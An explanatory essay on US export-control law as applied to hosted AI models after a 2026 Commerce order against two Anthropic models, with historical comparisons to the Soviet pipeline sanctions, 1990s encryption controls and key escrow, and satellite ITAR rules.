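# US controls on access to AI models and the friction they cause with allies

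## How US export law reaches an AI user abroad

Export controls are laws that require government permission before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign places or foreign people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on commercial products and on "dual-use" products, meaning those with both civilian and military applications. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used these rules to order the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from two commercial models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called this the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

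Allied countries use American models, and some of their governments help test them for dangerous abilities. A control that Washington imposes alone therefore affects partners as well as rivals, and it may weaken the partners' cooperation on AI safety. That cooperation consists of testing models together, sharing incident reports, writing common standards, and coordinating the restrictions governments place on others.

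### Four things a government can restrict

A government that wants to control AI can restrict four different things, only two of which cross a border in the ordinary sense.

Chips are the simplest case because they are physical goods that someone has to ship. BIS already requires licenses for advanced chips, depending on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licenses for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

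Remote use of computing power means renting those same chips over the internet. The chip stays in its data center and the customer sends it work. IANS (2026), in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, quoted Representative Josh Gottheimer's complaint in June that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy". (Commerce restricted China's use of such rentals in November, in a rule that Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, discusses.)

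Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They amount to a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without asking its maker. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself.

Most customers of a company like Anthropic get hosted access. The user sends a prompt to the provider's servers, the model runs there, and an answer comes back. The model's weights are never sent to the user, so if this is an export, it is not obvious what the provider has exported.

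### From the statute to a license requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes these controls, and BIS carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Working out whether a transaction needs permission takes roughly three steps.

The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology, and defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The definition of an item does not list services. In *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, BIS claims jurisdiction over every item inside the United States and every item of US origin wherever it is, with certain exclusions. BIS also claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods if their controlled American content exceeds a set share, generally 25 percent by value, or 10 percent for the most heavily restricted destinations.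 For some items, any amount is enough. The exclusions include software that its owner has published for anyone to pass on, so a model whose weights are free to download and share generally falls outside the rules.

The foreign direct product rule reaches further. It can cover a good that a foreign company made abroad with no American parts, if the good is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is the direct product of such technology or software. A chip from a Taiwanese factory full of American machinery can fall under US law this way. BIS extended the idea to AI in the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which treated certain model weights trained abroad on listed chips as the product of such a plant. In May 2025, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the rule and would not enforce it (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new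 enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, 2026), but the clause on weights was still in the regulations on August 17, 2026.

Sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deems it an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a member of certain protected groups. "Release" means an inspection that reveals the technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it. Releasing object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs and few people can read, is not a deemed export.

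A reexport is the transfer of an American item from one foreign country to another. If a German company sends an American item to Brazil, US law still applies to the shipment. If the company shows American source code to a Brazilian engineer in Munich, that is a deemed reexport. BIS has relaxed the rule on deemed reexports for allies. A foreign company with permission to hold the technology may share it with permanent employees who are nationals only of countries on a list of close partners, such as France, as long as the sharing takes place in one of those countries or in the United States.

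An item can be subject to the EAR and still not need a license. Whether it needs one depends on how BIS classifies it, where it is going, who will use it and what for. License requirements usually vary by country. For example, showing controlled source code to a French citizen in California requires a license only if sending it to France would, or if a separate rule applies because of the person or the purpose.

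BIS can skip most of this by sending an "is informed" letter. Such a letter notifies its recipient of additional license requirements for specific items going to specific entities or destinations, or for specific activities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024). BIS issues no public rule first, and the government does not publish the letters. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before imposing public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Those letters dealt with particular counterparties, so a letter that covered every foreign national in the world was new.

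The letter's recipient has few of the usual protections. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and defend the result in court. The U.S. Code exempts export control from those parts of the act. The President must still notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR, but a letter to one company is not an amendment. A company can still argue in court that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute, but it can't bring the ordinary challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act.

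### BIS's older answer on hosted software

In October 2008 BIS received a request to explain how its rules applied to cloud computing, then a young business. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion of January 13, 2009 that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS wrote that the provider therefore need not ask about the customer's nationality.

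The opinion had limits. Controlled software that the provider sends to the customer is still an export, and so are unpublished manuals. A separate restriction, which also covers services, applies to a provider that knows its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Treasury sanctions might also apply, and BIS warned that a provider's obligations could change with the facts.

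In a January 2011 opinion, BIS applied the same reasoning to the provider's own staff. It concluded that because the provider exports nothing, the provider needs no deemed-export license for the foreign IT administrators who maintain its systems, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) reported.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addressed the case closest to hosted AI, in which the provider supplies both the software and the machine, and customers use an application on a US server without ever downloading it. BIS wrote, "There is no export of software." Some foreign government agencies could therefore use encryption software on an American server even though they would have needed a license to download it. DeButts (2014) wrote that, with this opinion, companies selling software as an online service could serve customers abroad without triggering export authorization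 requirements.

The same conclusion seems to apply if the application is a language model, but there are two reasons for caution. First, BIS acknowledged in a subordinate clause of the 2014 opinion that "there may be export of technology in this context". Second, under the EAR, advisory opinions do not count as determinations about what is "subject to the EAR", so a company that relies on them is relying on BIS not to change its position.

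### Why a hosted model is a hard case

The government's most promising argument comes from Rozenshtein's reading, which focuses on a model's answers rather than the model itself. If a model explains to someone abroad how to build a tool for cyberattacks, and BIS controls tools of that kind, the explanation may itself be "information necessary" to develop the tool. It would then count as technology, and the provider has certainly sent it. The 2014 clause about technology allows for this reading. But the argument covers only particular answers, and most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with controlled items. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government must also argue that the provider's filters cannot block the dangerous answers, which is a factual claim about a particular product at a particular time.

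Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also addresses an argument based on distillation, the practice of training a new model on a large number of another model's answers. If a rival could copy the model's abilities by asking enough questions, access might amount to a slow release of the model itself. The essay replies that people can also reverse-engineer source code from object code, with effort, yet BIS leaves object code out of its definition of a deemed export. BIS also explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. This reasoning seems right for foreign nationals inside the United States. It is weaker for users abroad, because the exception for object code applies only to deemed exports, and a company that sends object code to Paris has exported it. For those users, the better reply is the one from 2009 and 2014, that the provider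 has not sent the model anywhere.

Commerce could also try to use a December 2024 provision on software keys, under which a key that lets someone use a program needs the same permission as the program itself. A password for a hosted model is somewhat like such a key, but BIS appears to have written the provision for license keys that unlock or renew a copy the customer already has.

Export law also has a free-speech limit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, protects "informational materials". In the 2018 Act, Congress barred Commerce, with a narrow exception, from restricting the export of any item that the sanctions statute protects. The Harvard Law Review essay's view that the EAR lack this limit therefore seems hasty. Whether a model or its answers count as informational materials is disputed, including in a lawsuit filed on June 23, 2026 over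 the Anthropic order.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill before Congress, offers a direct fix by adding "remote access" to the 2018 Act alongside exports and reexports. It defines the term as a foreign person's access, over a network, to a controlled item in another location, when the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That definition would fit both rented chips and hosted models, as well as a foreigner in California using a server in Oregon. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* record, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* page listed no action after January 13.

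Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to act. The inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislatures often write into law powers that an agency might already have. The Senate sponsors say only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

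### One engineer, three routes to the model

Suppose the US Commerce Department requires a license before any foreign national, anywhere, may use a certain AI model. The model runs on servers in Oregon, and a French engineer wants to use it.

The engineer starts at her desk in Paris. The 2009 and 2014 opinions allowed the provider to serve her without asking who she is, but the new rule requires it to refuse her. The obvious method is to block France using network and billing addresses, but this tests location, while the rule is based on nationality. The block shuts out an American at the next desk, whom the rule doesn't restrict, and lets the engineer through if she routes her connection through New York. To comply exactly, the provider needs proof of citizenship or US immigration status from everyone, including Americans.

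Then she moves to California on a work visa. Her location now tells the provider nothing useful. She is still a foreign person, and she stops being one on the day she becomes a permanent resident, so the provider has to collect immigration documents and keep them current. The ordinary deemed-export rules would have asked whether she was receiving technology or source code, and then whether a transfer to France needed a license. A blanket nationality rule drops both questions. (If she worked for the provider and handled the weights themselves, the deemed-export rules would fit her well. Rozenshtein points out that a control of that kind could bar some of the researchers best placed to fix the problem.)

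In the last version she never contacts the provider. Her employer, a US company, has built a coding assistant that calls the model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. She gives the assistant a task in the evening, and it makes several hundred calls overnight, mixed with calls for her American colleagues. The provider sees only the American company's account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that compliance duties may extend to API calls, internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that routes prompts to a controlled model, and that indirect use by foreign employees can be a deemed export.

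So the provider has to make its customer check users' nationality. It can require a contractual promise that no foreign national is behind any call, or a nationality label on each request. The customer then has to sort its staff by citizenship and find every tool that might reach the model, including those that switch to the newest version automatically or fall back on it when another model fails. A provider without such arrangements can comply quickly only by switching the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

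### Where the rules meet safety cooperation

A government tester in London is in the same legal position as the engineer in Paris. A nationality rule would stop shared testing along with all other use unless it exempted official evaluators. Tests that need the model weights are even harder to arrange, because sending weights abroad is an export under any reading of the law.

Incident reports raise less difficulty because the EAR does not cover published information or information that falls outside its definition of technology. A confidential warning that explains exactly how somebody got a model to write working attack code could meet that definition, though, and a foreign partner would most want that sort of detail. BIS has already excluded technology and software under light or no specific controls from the EAR when people release them for work on a common standard that is public or that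 they intend to publish.

The 2018 Act requires the government to attempt only one form of cooperation, coordinated restrictions. Congress instructed the President to "seek to secure the cooperation of other governments" so that their controls are as consistent with American ones as possible, but did not require him to obtain it. Because the ordinary route to court review is gone, an ally that Washington never consulted has little means of enforcing this duty.

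## The Soviet pipeline and encryption disputes, 1981 to 2000

An ally that objects to a US export control can do little about it in an American court, but it can order its own companies to ignore the control, decline to adopt a matching one, or help its industry supply what the US withholds. European governments did all of these things in two disputes, one about a Soviet gas pipeline and the other about encryption software.

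For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed on restrictions in advance through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Each member enforced CoCom's lists through its own laws, but any member could veto another's export license. *The Wassenaar Arrangement and Encryption Exports* (Shehadeh, 1999) describes intense debate over which civilian goods belonged on the lists, since each member interpreted "dual-use" to suit its own economy. A member that wanted a tighter rule than the others would accept had to impose it alone.

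### The pipeline sanctions of 1981–82

In 1981 several Western European companies held contracts to equip a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Poland's government declared martial law on December 13. President Reagan blamed Moscow and banned sales of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union from December 30. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that the ban stopped General Electric from exporting rotors for the compressors the Europeans were to supply. General Electric's contract for turbine parts was worth $175 million, according to Multinational Monitor (1982).

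The ban did not stop the French company Alsthom-Atlantique from making the rotors itself with technology licensed from General Electric. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that manufactured with American technology under license. The Congressional Research Service listed John Brown in Britain, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy among the other companies affected. The extension worked much like today's foreign direct product rule, except that these companies had received the technology and signed their contracts before Reagan imposed it.

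A confidential US government document, *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation*, gives two reasons the United States opposed the pipeline. It would make Western Europe dependent on Soviet gas, and the Soviet Union would spend the earnings on advanced technology with strategic uses.

The European Community (1982) formally protested on August 12 and called on Washington to withdraw the sanctions. France went further and ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, an American company, to ship its compressors despite the American ban, so the subsidiary had to break either French or American law. Britain gave its own companies similar orders under a 1980 law against foreign interference in trade. The Commerce Department responded by cutting off the supply of American goods to companies that shipped. *The Reagan Pipeline Sanctions* (2016) cites a July 1982 press report in which administration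 officials said a court might have to decide whether the ban was enforceable abroad.

Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, less than five months after extending them, and wrote to allied leaders about it on November 12 (*Reagan letter to Thatcher*, 1982). Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that British companies had been incurring heavy penalties "simply through striving to fulfil their existing contracts" (Hansard, 1982).

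The sanctions did not stop the pipeline, and they cost American companies business. A spokesman for Caterpillar, the American maker of heavy machinery, said that Moscow was already discussing an order for 150 pipelaying machines with its Japanese competitor Komatsu. But the sanctions were also useful as a bargaining tool. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) that they had made the West notice how vulnerable the Soviet economy was to a common trade policy. When Reagan lifted the sanctions, the allies had just concluded talks in Washington on East-West economic relations, and Thatcher welcomed both the decision and the outcome of the talks. So the allies were willing to negotiate shared restrictions while refusing to let Washington give orders to companies on their soil.

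### Cryptography on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For a long time its main users were soldiers and diplomats, and the State Department regulated its export as a munition. The rules covered ideas as well as products. An employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, once warned an engineering society that a conference talk by Stanford cryptographers might violate export law. The speakers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The Council, which advises the US government on science, had appointed a committee of 16 people, 13 of them with security clearances, to review all of US encryption policy.

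By the 1990s companies wanted encryption in ordinary software, but the munitions rules were poorly suited to that market. The State Department had no deadline for deciding on a license and could refuse one on very general grounds, without judicial review. If a product moved to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, officials had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds for refusal, and had to consider whether foreign companies already sold an equivalent.

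In 1992 the government agreed with a software trade association that mass-market programs could move to the Commerce list if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council committee found no analytical basis for the number 40 and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise. The same deal set a 512-bit limit on the public-key numbers that two computers use to agree on a shared secret key. That limit caused problems as late as 2015.

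By informal practice, banks and US-controlled companies abroad could usually get stronger encryption. Other users had more difficulty getting it. The committee heard about a break-in at a multinational's support office in China, where Chinese nationals apparently copied papers and computer files. File encryption would have limited the damage, but the multinational could not easily deploy it there because a Chinese company owned the site.

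### What the key lengths meant

A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys. Each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who tries every key. The table below assumes a machine that tries 88 billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
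| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average, the attacker finds the key halfway through the search. Lengthening the key from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work by 65,536, and lengthening it from 56 to 128 bits multiplies the work by about 5 × 10²¹. At 128 bits, the search would take roughly nine billion times the age of the universe.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, used such a machine to break a message encrypted with DES, the US government's 56-bit standard cipher. The machine had cost less than $250,000, most of it for one-time research and design, and had more than 37,000 search units working in parallel, according to Rambus, a chip company that later bought one of the firms behind the design. It found the key in 56 hours. At 88 billion keys a second, it had tried about a quarter of the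 possible keys by then, while an average search would have to try half.

The 40-bit limit had looked weak well before that. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 an MIT student also broke one in eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer. That month *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) estimated that a hacker with a $400 programmable chip could recover a 40-bit key in five hours for eight cents.

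### Key escrow and Lotus Notes

The Clinton administration responded with key escrow. People could have strong encryption as long as a trusted third party held a copy of the key, which police could obtain with legal authority. In 1993 the administration promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones with escrow built in. In August 1995 it offered easier export for software with keys of up to 64 bits if the keys were "properly escrowed". In November 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department and let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in "key recovery", a newer name for much the same idea.

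Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, sold Notes, an email and document-sharing program for large organizations. It made its own deal with the US government because it wanted to give foreign customers encryption keys longer than 40 bits. The developer Ray Ozzie said the company was "desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution" (IEEE, *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government*, 1996).

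The Notes engineer Charlie Kaufman (1996), in *Re: Lotus Notes*, published the details. For each message the program picked a random 64-bit key. In the international edition it then took 24 of those bits, encrypted them with a public key that the US government had supplied, and attached the result to the message. Only the government had the matching private key. An ordinary eavesdropper had to search all 64 bits, while the government could decrypt its 24 and search the other 40. At the speed in the table, the government would need at most 12 seconds and anyone else up to six and a half years. (Notes did not use DES, so the comparison is rough.)

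To prevent users from stripping out the attached field, the recipient's copy of Notes recomputed it from the message key and the government's public key, and would not decrypt the message if the result did not match. Messages between users of the North American edition had no such field.

Sweden noticed late. On November 18, 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that the country had 400,000 to 500,000 Notes users, among them 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax officials and staff of the defense department. The defense department's head of data security told the paper that he had not known about the arrangement. Neither had parliament's director, who objected that parliament handled sensitive material and that no outsider, Washington included, should hold the keys to it. Some 60 companies had answered a survey by the Swedish employers' federation, and they absolutely did not want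 keys deposited in the United States. (These details come from an English translation that Dull (1997), in *The Key Escrow Shoe Drops in Sweden*, circulated.)

Kaufman replied to this sort of criticism in 1999, writing that the arrangement had "never been a secret" because Lotus had announced it in a press release in January 1996. He also argued that the export version of Notes was as secure against the US government as any product that could legally be exported, and more secure against everyone else. He seems to be right on both points, but the comparison with other exportable products did not address the Swedes' concern. They had learned from a newspaper that a friendly government could get into their parliament's mail more easily than anyone else could, and that Lotus could not tell them which American agencies held the key or under what rules.

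### Whether the controls worked

The security agencies never expected to keep strong encryption from the world forever. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that their ability to intercept communications would inevitably decline, but they wanted to delay that decline. Licensing also helped them because any company that wanted to export an encryption product had to explain to the government how it worked.

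There was decent evidence that the controls delayed the spread of encryption. A large share of the world's intercepted traffic was still unencrypted. American companies made more than half of all information technology sales, and a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Lotus opposed the controls but conceded in a technical paper that "by one very important measure export controls have been a success", since no encryption had come into mass use worldwide.

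The Commerce Department's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000) added that terrorists and drug smugglers could hide behind encryption. It also argued that only a few countries could make highly sophisticated products and that those countries generally shared American security concerns. On this view, a control could work if the United States persuaded those few countries to join it.

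Critics answered with counts of encryption products. The company Trusted Information Systems had identified 1,181 foreign and American products by March 1996. Shehadeh cites a later count in which the number of foreign products rose by 149, or 22 percent, between December 1997 and May 1999. In *International Cryptography*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) complained that officials first denied that foreign products existed and then, when studies found hundreds, dismissed them all as no good.

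The committee thought both sides were partly right. It examined the brochures and manuals of several foreign products and found serious flaws, including one product that accepted a single-character password, but it had no reason to think comparable American products were better on average. Major powers tended to use their own ciphers, which controls on American products could not affect. The committee could not tell how much of the delay in adopting encryption was due to the controls, because Americans, who faced no restrictions at home, hardly used encryption either.

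The export rules also affected the encryption that Americans used. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and Canada. The downloadable version was limited to 40 bits because people abroad could download it too, and most Americans used that version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often would not. Making two editions of a product cost money, and about half of the industry's sales were abroad, so many companies made one edition with weak encryption for everybody.

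In 1996, the committee recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them (National Research Council). It wanted to make 56-bit DES easily exportable but keep limits on stronger products for a while to "buy time" for the agencies to adapt. The EFF's machine broke DES in 1998, and at the end of that year the government freed 56-bit products for export to nearly everyone. By then, they no longer offered much protection against a well-funded attacker.

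### Washington asks its allies to join

CoCom dissolved in 1994. Shehadeh writes that, with other countries free to set their own rules, the administration saw that it could not maintain its policy without broad international support. It sought that support at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 29 mostly rich countries that was drafting guidelines on cryptography. Britain and France supported the American plan for key escrow, but the OECD rejected it in March 1997 (Statewatch, *EU: OECD rejects US-UK-France plan*). The final guidelines let each government decide whether to allow official access to keys. According to Shehadeh, this was the only principle in the document that made no recommendation.

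The next venue was the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 countries, including Russia, had adopted in 1996 to replace CoCom. It was much looser than CoCom because members could not veto one another's licenses, and one member could approve a sale that another had refused. Israel, India and South Africa, which made encryption products, did not belong. Wassenaar's control list covered encryption but exempted mass-market software of any key length. The United States declined to apply that exemption, so its companies competed with foreign ones that faced lighter rules.

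In December 1998 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a compromise. They lifted controls on all products with keys of up to 56 bits and on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, but imposed controls on stronger mass-market software, which had been exempt. Washington presented the deal as closing a loophole. The German economics ministry said in a press release that the members had relaxed the controls and that "certain states" had failed to win special treatment for key recovery (translated by Kuner (1998) in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar*).

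Both governments described the deal accurately, but they had different products in mind. The deal helped a German maker of 56-bit hardware but hurt a German publisher of 128-bit software. The boards that oversee internet standards focused mainly on the harm to software and said they "deplore" the changes (IAB, *1998 Statements on Cryptography*, 1998). Washington got a common limit only after it gave up on key recovery. The 64-bit cap was due to lapse after two years unless all members renewed it, and they dropped it in December 2000.

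Attorney General Janet Reno wrote to the German justice minister in May 1999 that some members of the agreement still did not control encryption software distributed over the internet, either because it was in the public domain or because they did not regulate intangible exports. She warned that unless they acted, the internet would "render Wassenaar's controls immaterial". The German online magazine Telepolis published the letter (*USA urges ban on encryption products over the Internet*). An adviser at the economics ministry would not confirm that the letter existed, but told the magazine that German policy rested on the free availability of encryption and that Germany could not meet such a demand.

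On June 2, 1999, the German cabinet adopted its first agreed policy on encryption, translated in Kuner (1999), *Announcement of German Government Crypto Policy*. The government would not restrict encryption products inside Germany and would promote their use. It called German companies' ability to make secure products indispensable for the security of the state, the economy and society, and promised to make those companies more competitive. Investigators would have to rely on better technical tools, and ministries would report on the policy's effects in two years.

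France's change was sharper, because its law had been stricter than America's. French law restricted domestic use of encryption, and a 1996 statute required anyone who wanted keys longer than 40 bits to deposit them with a third party. On January 19, 1999, Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that France would immediately raise the limit for free use to 128 bits and end compulsory escrow. He gave the growth of electronic espionage as a reason (Young, *France Allows 128 Bit Crypto*, 1999). That May, the government told a member of parliament that it had also feared a strict law would isolate France from its main partners (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 21359*, 1999). France kept the export controls on encryption above 56 bits that its international commitments required.

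Within two years of the OECD vote, one of Washington's two main supporters there had abandoned mandatory escrow, and Britain dropped its own plans for it in May 1999. The allies continued to control exports together, but they rejected the part of the American policy that would have weakened protection for their own citizens and companies, some of whom worried about American spies as well as criminals.

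### The Bernstein case and the end of the limits

The administration was also losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a munitions license, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge in San Francisco held that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, by two votes to one. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's victory therefore never became binding precedent for the circuit, though another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

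The US relaxed its encryption export rules in stages. From December 31, 1998, companies could ship 56-bit products almost anywhere, and 128-bit products to banks, health providers and online merchants in 46 countries. On September 16, 1999, the administration announced that it would allow exports of products with any key length to businesses and other nongovernment users after a single technical review. It released the regulations on January 14, 2000. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, write that industry saw them as a victory after a long struggle with the government.

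It is hard to say how much the allies contributed to that. Representative Bob Goodlatte credited his own bill, which was popular in Congress and would have forced much of the same change. Software companies had also lobbied for years, the Bernstein case was pending, and foreign competitors were gaining. Other governments did remove one argument against the change by refusing to adopt key recovery, since American companies would have borne its cost alone.

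The agencies kept the technical review, through which they had always learned how products worked, and they still reviewed sales of strong encryption to foreign governments. In fiscal year 1999, before the last changes, Commerce approved 1,517 of 1,749 license applications and denied 20, or about one percent, though companies rarely apply for what they expect officials to refuse. The liberalization lasted. Two years after the changes, Diffie and Landau titled a follow-up article *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*.

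### FREAK and Logjam

Many servers still offered the weak encryption 15 years after the legal limits that had required it ended. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the server first agree on which encryption methods to use. In the 1990s programmers added "export-grade" options to that negotiation so that American and foreign software could connect.

In March 2015 researchers at INRIA and Microsoft disclosed an attack they named FREAK. An attacker on the network between the browser and the server alters the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit public key, the old legal maximum. Programming errors made many browsers accept this key even though they had not requested it. The attacker then has to factor a 512-bit number, which by 2015 took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers used one weak key for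 a long time, so factoring it once could expose many connections. About a quarter of secure web servers still supplied such keys on request, and the NSA's public website was vulnerable.

That May, a team with some of the same members disclosed Logjam, an attack that used the 512-bit option in Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on keys. Most of the computation needed to break a connection depends on a large prime number that servers can share, and 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

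Software makers fixed both flaws soon after learning of them. Careless maintenance was partly to blame, since nobody had to keep the old options after 2000. But programmers had added those options only because of the export rules, and the flaws put American users at risk along with everyone else.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Anyone with an encryption program could make exact copies of it at almost no cost, and a good programmer could write a new program from published algorithms. A foreign user of a hosted AI model has nothing to copy, and building a comparable model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which the United States also controls. A restriction on hosted access can therefore work much faster and more completely than the 40-bit limit did. This strengthens the agencies' case, especially if they only want a delay, but it also gives allies more to worry about. The Swedish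 parliament's copies of Notes would have kept running whatever the US government decided in 1997, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost two models as soon as the company switched them off.

Hosted access also requires more trust. Lotus had to build a special mechanism to make foreign mail easier for the US government to read, but the provider of a hosted model ordinarily receives its customers' prompts in readable form. A foreign ministry that uses one therefore relies on the company, and on the law the company obeys, to keep its prompts confidential. But a provider can retire a weakened export edition of a hosted model everywhere in a day, so a vulnerability like FREAK seems much less likely.

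The agencies also have a stronger reason to restrict AI models than they had to restrict encryption. Encryption mostly protects people, and governments objected to it because it hid things from them, whereas an AI model can help someone carry out an attack. But models that find flaws in software are useful to the people who have to repair those flaws, and one of the National Research Council's points still applies. Attackers look for the weakest part of a network, so if American companies share networks with foreign suppliers and customers, withholding good defenses from those suppliers and customers leaves the American companies exposed too.

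Open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download, are much closer to encryption. Nobody can recall a copy once it is abroad, and the American exemption for published software resembles Wassenaar's exemption for software in the public domain. One difference is that running a large model still takes powerful hardware, which a 1990s encryption program did not need. If an open-weight model can do nearly what a restricted hosted model does, Washington has the problem that Reno described to the Germans in 1999, and it would again need the agreement of every country where someone might publish such a model.

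## Satellite export rules and the loss of foreign customers, 1999 to 2014

Congress tightened export rules on satellites while the Clinton administration was loosening those on encryption, another civilian technology with military uses. From March 15, 1999, US export law treated all commercial communications satellites, and nearly all parts made for them, as weapons. European companies began to advertise satellites free of the controlled American parts, and for years American officials and executives cited those satellites as proof that strict controls drive allied customers away. There is good evidence that particular buyers left, but it is much harder to show that their departure changed the overall market.

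### Why Congress moved satellites

The State Department had licensed commercial satellites as munitions since 1976, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 1996 the government moved communications satellites to the Commerce Department's lighter rules for dual-use goods. That year a Chinese rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. Engineers from Loral and Hughes reviewed the Chinese account of the failure, disputed it and pointed to two other possible causes. The Defense Department concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the real fault, and that their companies had performed a defense service without a license. A congressional committee published these findings in 1999, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) reprints them.

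Congress feared that such advice would improve Chinese missiles. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1999, it returned satellites to the munitions list and took away the President's power to remove them. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) noted that satellites were the only dual-use goods that the law required to be on the list. But the violations had mainly concerned the rocket, as Hoffner points out in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020), and the companies' Commerce licenses had never covered rocket data.

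### What an allied buyer had to go through

Sellers of American satellite equipment needed a technical assistance agreement from the State Department before they could hold technical talks with a European company or bid for its business. The average wait for an agreement rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006. The largest contracts also went to Congress, a step that one manufacturer said added at least two months.

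The French company Sodern makes star trackers, instruments that determine which way a satellite is pointing. Its chief executive told the trade newspaper SpaceNews in 2005 that getting a license for American components took "a very long time". Under ITAR, Sodern could not buy American processors in bulk and keep them in stock. It had to know the final customer and the launch provider before ordering, and by then it was already working to a deadline.

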